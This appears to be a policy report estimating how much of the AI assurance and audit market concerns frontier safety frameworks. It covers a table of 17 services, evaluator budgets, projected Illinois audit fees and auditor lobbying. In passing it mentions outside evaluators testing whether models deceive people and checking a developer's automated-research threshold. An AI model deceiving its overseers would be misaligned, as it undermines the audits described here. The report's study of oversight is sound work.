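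METR does not have enough people to audit every large developer in the depth it has attempted at Anthropic. The accounting firms have plenty of people but would need to bring in outside experts, and the law does not specify how much expertise an audit requires. A firm with some experience of hiring such experts could contract two of them for a week, have a partner sign the report and argue that it had met the standard.

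## How much of the market is built around frontier safety frameworks

Very little of the AI assurance market is built around frontier safety frameworks, although nobody appears to have published an official figure. DSIT's estimate for the UK does not separate work for frontier developers from work for other companies. None of 17 services, exams and programmes from across the market names a frontier safety framework as something to test against. Based on public evidence, outside evaluation of frontier developers is equivalent to perhaps 2% to 8% of the UK market, but most of it falls outside the market as DSIT defines it. Legally required audits could add tens of millions of dollars a year from 2028.

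### What the services test against

The table sorts the 17 entries by the criteria named in their public material. "Frontier" means a frontier safety framework, or a law or code that relies on one, such as Illinois's SB 315 or the EU's code of practice. "General" means any other standard or law, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF, the EU AI Act or New York City's law on hiring tools. Professional standards such as ISAE 3000 do not count as criteria, because they govern how accountants work but don't specify what they test.

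| Entry | Criteria named | Group |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | ISO/IEC 42001 | General |
| KPMG | SOC, FedRAMP, SWIFT, HITRUST | General |
| Deloitte | SOC, its own Trustworthy AI framework | General |
| EY | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST AI RMF, SOC | General |
| Schellman | ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 | General |
| Sensiba | AIUC-1 | General |
| British Standards Institution | ISO/IEC 24027, AIUC-1 | General |
| Eticas | New York City's hiring law | General |
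| Holistic AI | New York City's hiring law | General |
| DCI Consulting Group | New York City's hiring law | General |
| BABL AI | New York City's hiring law | General |
| Armilla | None in Wahl's account | None |
| AIUC-1 | Its own requirements, drawn from ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and others | General |
| AIGP exam | EU AI Act, NIST AI RMF | General |
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit exam | Laws and standards, as part of governance and risk | General |
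| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor exams | ISO/IEC 42001 | General |
| UK programme | None chosen yet | None |

The count is 0 frontier, 15 general and 2 with no criterion.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The UK programme is preparing rules for assessors and has not yet chosen a standard for the systems they assess. But the UK government mentions ISO/IEC 24027 as a possible basis for a future certificate, so the programme could arguably count as general. The AIGP exam covers the EU AI Act, which includes duties for makers of the most capable models, but it is in the general group because most of the Act concerns other systems. Deloitte also claims expertise in "AI regulatory requirements", which might include the Illinois law, but does not name it.

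EY and Schellman come closest to the frontier group. EY published guidance for boards on the White House Accord, written by Smith and colleagues, and Schellman's chief executive has argued publicly about who should do the assessments the Accord calls for. Neither the guidance nor the argument is a service that tests a developer against its safety framework. Counting any published interest in assessing frontier developers would raise the total to two out of 17.

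Four of the 17 entries depend on AIUC-1 and four on the New York City law, so the entries are also not independent evidence. Twelve of the entries are firms. Even in a random sample of 12 firms, finding no frontier work would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true share as high as 22%. These 12 were not chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### What public pages can miss

The table's biggest gap is in frontier testing, because the specialists it lists mostly sell to ordinary businesses. Brundage and colleagues name other organisations that test frontier models or their safeguards, including Irregular, Gray Swan and Haize Labs. Adding METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, all coded as frontier, would raise the count to 4 out of 21, or 19%. A few small organisations can change the percentage that much because each counts as much as Deloitte. The count is therefore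 evidence of what sellers commonly offer, but a poor guide to the share of spending that goes to frontier work.

Some work is also confidential. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment of its models without naming the assessors, so a firm could be testing a developer's promises without saying so on its website. KPMG's offer to attest to "defined standards or frameworks" is broad enough to include such work.

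Ordinary security audits are harder to classify. Some leading developers buy SOC 2 reports, as many other software companies do. A developer's framework might promise that only authorised staff can reach its model weights, and an accountant might test the access controls on the same servers for a SOC 2 report. The test supports the framework, but the developer would probably have bought the report anyway because its business customers ask for one. Counting all such work as framework assurance would exaggerate the frameworks' influence.

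Public pages can also make the market look larger than it is, because firms can advertise services they haven't sold. Several firms will probably advertise audits under the Illinois law before 2028, and some of them may never win a client. Latham & Watkins advise developers to start looking for auditors now, and suggest that firms with experience of SOC 2 or algorithmic audits might acquire the missing expertise in time. A table like this one could therefore look quite different in a year, even if nobody had completed a frontier audit.

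### The evaluators' staff and budgets

Staff numbers give a better idea of scale. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only "a few hundred" full-time employees, mostly in specialised non-profits and government institutes, focus on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research at 15 to 20 and the UK AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff. If "a few hundred" means 200 to 500 people, the field is equivalent to 1.6% to 4.0% of the 12,572 jobs DSIT estimates.

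Budgets give a higher figure of about £80 million, equivalent to 8% of the £1.01 billion UK market. The AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, and METR's reported annual revenue of $14 million is about £11 million at $1.30 to the pound. This report has no comparable published figure for Apollo, but 15 to 20 people at an assumed £200,000 each would cost £3 million to £4 million. METR has since raised $71 million in commitments. If it spent all of that in one year, which is unlikely, the total would be equivalent to about 12% of the UK market.

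Budgets probably overstate the field's size, because GVA excludes what an organisation buys from others, and evaluators spend heavily on computing. The AI Security Institute also funds other groups, including METR, so some money may be counted twice. A public body's value added is roughly its staff pay plus the wear on its equipment. If half of the £80 million went on pay, the field would equal about 4% of the UK market, which is the top of the range estimated from staff numbers.

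Neither comparison gives a true market share. The £1.01 billion covers only the UK, while some of the evaluators are American. DSIT leaves out non-profits and public bodies' in-house work, so nearly all of the £80 million is missing from its total. DSIT's figures also describe early 2024, while the evaluators' figures are from 2025 or later.

Much of the evaluators' work also has little to do with frameworks. They develop new tests, study how models behave and publish research. METR's November review of Anthropic considered whether the company had crossed its own threshold for automated research. Few other outside assessments are known to have used a developer's framework in this way. The share of assurance that depends directly on frameworks is therefore probably well below the 2% to 8% for frontier evaluation as a whole.

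The developers' own staff do far more testing than outsiders do. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the developers' computing budget, people and specialised tools. If the frameworks disappeared, the biggest change might be in the developers' internal work, which market estimates don't count.

### Why the UK's £11 million is not a market share

The UK's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is for managing risks from highly capable AI. The fund equals about 1.1% of the market's estimated annual GVA, but that percentage is not the share of the market that concerns frontier risks.

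The £11 million is government spending over several years, while GVA measures what firms produce in one year. The contract for the National Physical Laboratory's centre, which seems to account for most of the fund, averages about £2.6 million a year, or 0.26% of the GVA estimate. Most of this money will pay a public laboratory to develop measurement methods. If a private firm later used one of those methods to test a bank's chatbot, the work would add to the market's GVA but be unrelated to a frontier framework.

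The fund's purpose also extends beyond the frameworks. According to *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund*, the fund concentrates on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. The government has also considered using it for pilots that help businesses adopt AI. Risks from a highly capable model can arise in organisations that have never published a safety framework, such as factories and hospitals.

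### What required audits could be worth

The Illinois law is the clearest source of future audit income tied to frameworks, because it requires auditors to check whether developers follow their frameworks. The law came with no official count of the developers it covers and no estimate of audit fees, so any figure for total income depends on assumptions.

Six companies signed the White House Accord, and 12 have frontier safety frameworks. Some of the 12 may fall below the law's thresholds for revenue or computing power, but the law can cover foreign developers that operate partly in Illinois, and more companies will probably cross the thresholds by 2028. Twenty is a generous upper limit for the number of companies covered.

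Fees are even less certain. A fee of $500,000 might pay for a small accounting team and a few weeks of work by outside experts, while $3 million would pay for six specialists for a year at $500,000 each, a team as large as METR's at Anthropic. Financial audits of large companies suggest an upper limit. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues.

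| Developers covered | $0.5 million each | $3 million each | $25 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $3 million | $18 million | $150 million |
| 12 | $6 million | $36 million | $300 million |
| 20 | $10 million | $60 million | $500 million |

The upper estimate of $500 million is about £385 million, equivalent to 38% of the UK market in 2024. The middle estimate of $36 million is about £28 million, or 2.7%. The government's lower forecast implies a UK market of about £2 billion by 2028, when the audits begin. The upper estimate would then equal 19% of that market and the middle one 1.4%. These percentages compare fees with GVA, and American spending with a British market, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

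The upper estimate is almost certainly too high. At $500,000 per specialist, a $25 million fee would pay for 50 people, so auditing 20 developers would take 1,000. The whole field of frontier evaluation has only a few hundred. Even the middle estimate would require 72 specialists. Accounting firms could give some of the work to ordinary auditors, who cost less than AI specialists, but that would lower the fee.

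The Illinois audit is also narrower than an audit of a large company's accounts, because it covers compliance with a single safety law. Fines are at most $3 million per violation, so a developer worried only about fines would probably not spend $25 million a year to avoid them. Concern for its reputation could justify a higher fee. A shortage of auditors could also push fees up at first, since Latham & Watkins expects the law's requirements to limit how many qualify.

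Other promises could raise the middle estimate from $36 million to $90 million, if each of the six signatories of the White House Accord spent a further $3 million on that assessment and 12 developers each spent the same on outside tests under the EU code. This assumes that no developer combines the three jobs, although doing so would save money.

A federal requirement might not bring auditors many new clients. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes independent verification in one of its subtitles. The Illinois law probably already covers the largest developers, so a federal law with similar thresholds would mostly apply to the same companies. It would mainly help auditors by making them more confident that the work will last, which would make it easier to justify hiring specialists.

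### Whether auditors would defend the present frameworks

Auditors who earn fees from a legal requirement have a reason to oppose its repeal. If frontier audits become a large business, the industry might also defend weak frameworks because its income depends on them. But auditors can have a stake in keeping audits compulsory without having a stake in any particular framework.

Suppose a developer's framework promises biological weapons tests on every new model before employees use it, and an auditor earns $3 million a year checking this and similar promises. The auditor would have little reason to oppose a law that replaced the company's promises with a maximum level of risk set by the government. It would still have to inspect records, question staff and judge the tests, and could probably charge more because the work would be harder. But it would have a strong reason to oppose a law that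 gave the whole job to government inspectors, because it would lose the $3 million.

The second change is conceivable. Trump has said he is considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He gave no details, and the board might only read the auditors' reports. If it hired its own inspectors, private auditors could lose much more than they would from any change to the frameworks.

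The estimates above suggest that changes to the frameworks would barely affect most of the industry. Accountants who write SOC 2 reports and companies that audit hiring tools do not depend on frontier developers. Their basic skills also carry over to new criteria. For example, an accountant who can check whether a manager approved a model before its release can check the same thing against a stricter threshold.

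Auditors also have no single design to defend, because each developer has its own framework and revises it. An auditor with several clients already has to keep learning new criteria. Changes can even be profitable for auditors, because clients often pay for a gap assessment before the first audit against a new standard.

Even a small share of the total market could be most of one organisation's income. A specialist with 20 staff and an annual income of $5 million would earn 60% of it from a single $3 million audit. It might lobby harder than a Big Four firm, for which the same audit would be a tiny contract. Evaluators with narrow skills also have an interest in which tests a framework includes. Apollo Research, for example, would probably lose work if developers stopped testing whether their models deceive people. That gives Apollo a reason to argue for keeping and extending those tests,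 but not for keeping the rest of the framework as it is.

### What firms and evaluators have lobbied for

The public record contains several requests for audits or for rules about auditors, and hardly any defence of the frameworks' present content.

Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, recommend that governments require frontier audits when they buy AI. They leave open which standards auditors should use beyond existing laws and the developers' own policies, and mention a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how to meet it. They also criticise the present frameworks for often setting very high thresholds for unacceptable risk, and argue that auditors should be free to choose their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. Given these arguments, the industry is probably not trying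 to preserve the frameworks.

The paper does recommend carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since a developer could sue over an honest report that damaged its share price. Auditors usually have much less money than the companies they assess, and without protection they might refuse to assess the riskiest systems. The argument is reasonable, but auditors would be expected to make it.

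Schellman's chief executive, Desai, has asked for rules about assessors but not for any particular kind of framework. In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) also wants assurance to be affordable for smaller developers, which would help Schellman sell to many more companies than the few at the frontier.

California provides the clearest evidence, because it passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee (2026) names Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, as the source of one of them, SB 813. One of Fathom's staff co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues. BABL AI supported the other law, AB 1405 (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). BABL AI sells audits, so it has a direct interest in how the state regulates them.

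SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the state would recognise as competent to assess AI risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write two sets of criteria, one for compliance with California law and a more demanding one to recognise systems that went well beyond it. The governor approved the final law on 9 September, according to GovBuddy (2026). It replaces the commission with a state agency that convenes working groups to help identify standards. The agency must complete its main tasks by 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters. The criteria are therefore still undecided, and the working groups will be a good place to see what auditors ask for.

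Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry and forbids anyone outside it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Registration could keep out incompetent auditors, but it also protects established firms from new competitors. The article also describes a Virginia law that orders a study of licensing for AI auditors. These measures could strengthen existing auditors' position without protecting any framework.

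The coalition adds that state lawmakers are using the NIST AI RMF as a baseline for new standards. If California's working groups do the same, firms that already use general standards could enter the frontier market with criteria they know. They might then prefer NIST-based criteria to a developer's own framework and so have a reason to support change.

The Big Four are largely absent from this record. A California State Assembly analysis of AB 1405 lists three advocacy groups as supporters and no accounting firms. No Big Four firm is known to have made a public submission on the content of frontier frameworks. This is only weak evidence that they do not care, since they can lobby privately or through professional bodies.

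Potential customers have resisted some of the proposals. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechCA opposed AB 1405, arguing that comprehensive standards and qualified auditors did not yet exist. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted California to build on national and international accreditation instead of creating its own designation for verifiers. That would suit firms that already hold such accreditation, including Schellman.

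### Which changes auditors might resist

Auditors may still influence the frameworks by preferring promises that are easy to check. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether three managers signed a form before a model's release. Judging whether the model is safe enough to release could take months, and a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. If developers and auditors revise a framework together, both may be happy to require more forms and fewer difficult judgements, which could make the document longer and more precise but do little to reduce risk.

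Brundage and colleagues write that inspections of American financial auditors have repeatedly raised concerns about box-checking that can miss deeper faults. They propose that the body overseeing frontier AI auditors have many board members from outside both the AI and audit industries. Such a body could insist on difficult but useful criteria even if auditors found them inconvenient.

The developers have more reason than the auditors to defend the present frameworks, because they wrote them and would bear the cost of stricter ones. They also have more opportunity to do so, because the six signatories of the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, according to Mascellino. Auditors may end up testing the developers who hire them against standards those developers agreed among themselves.
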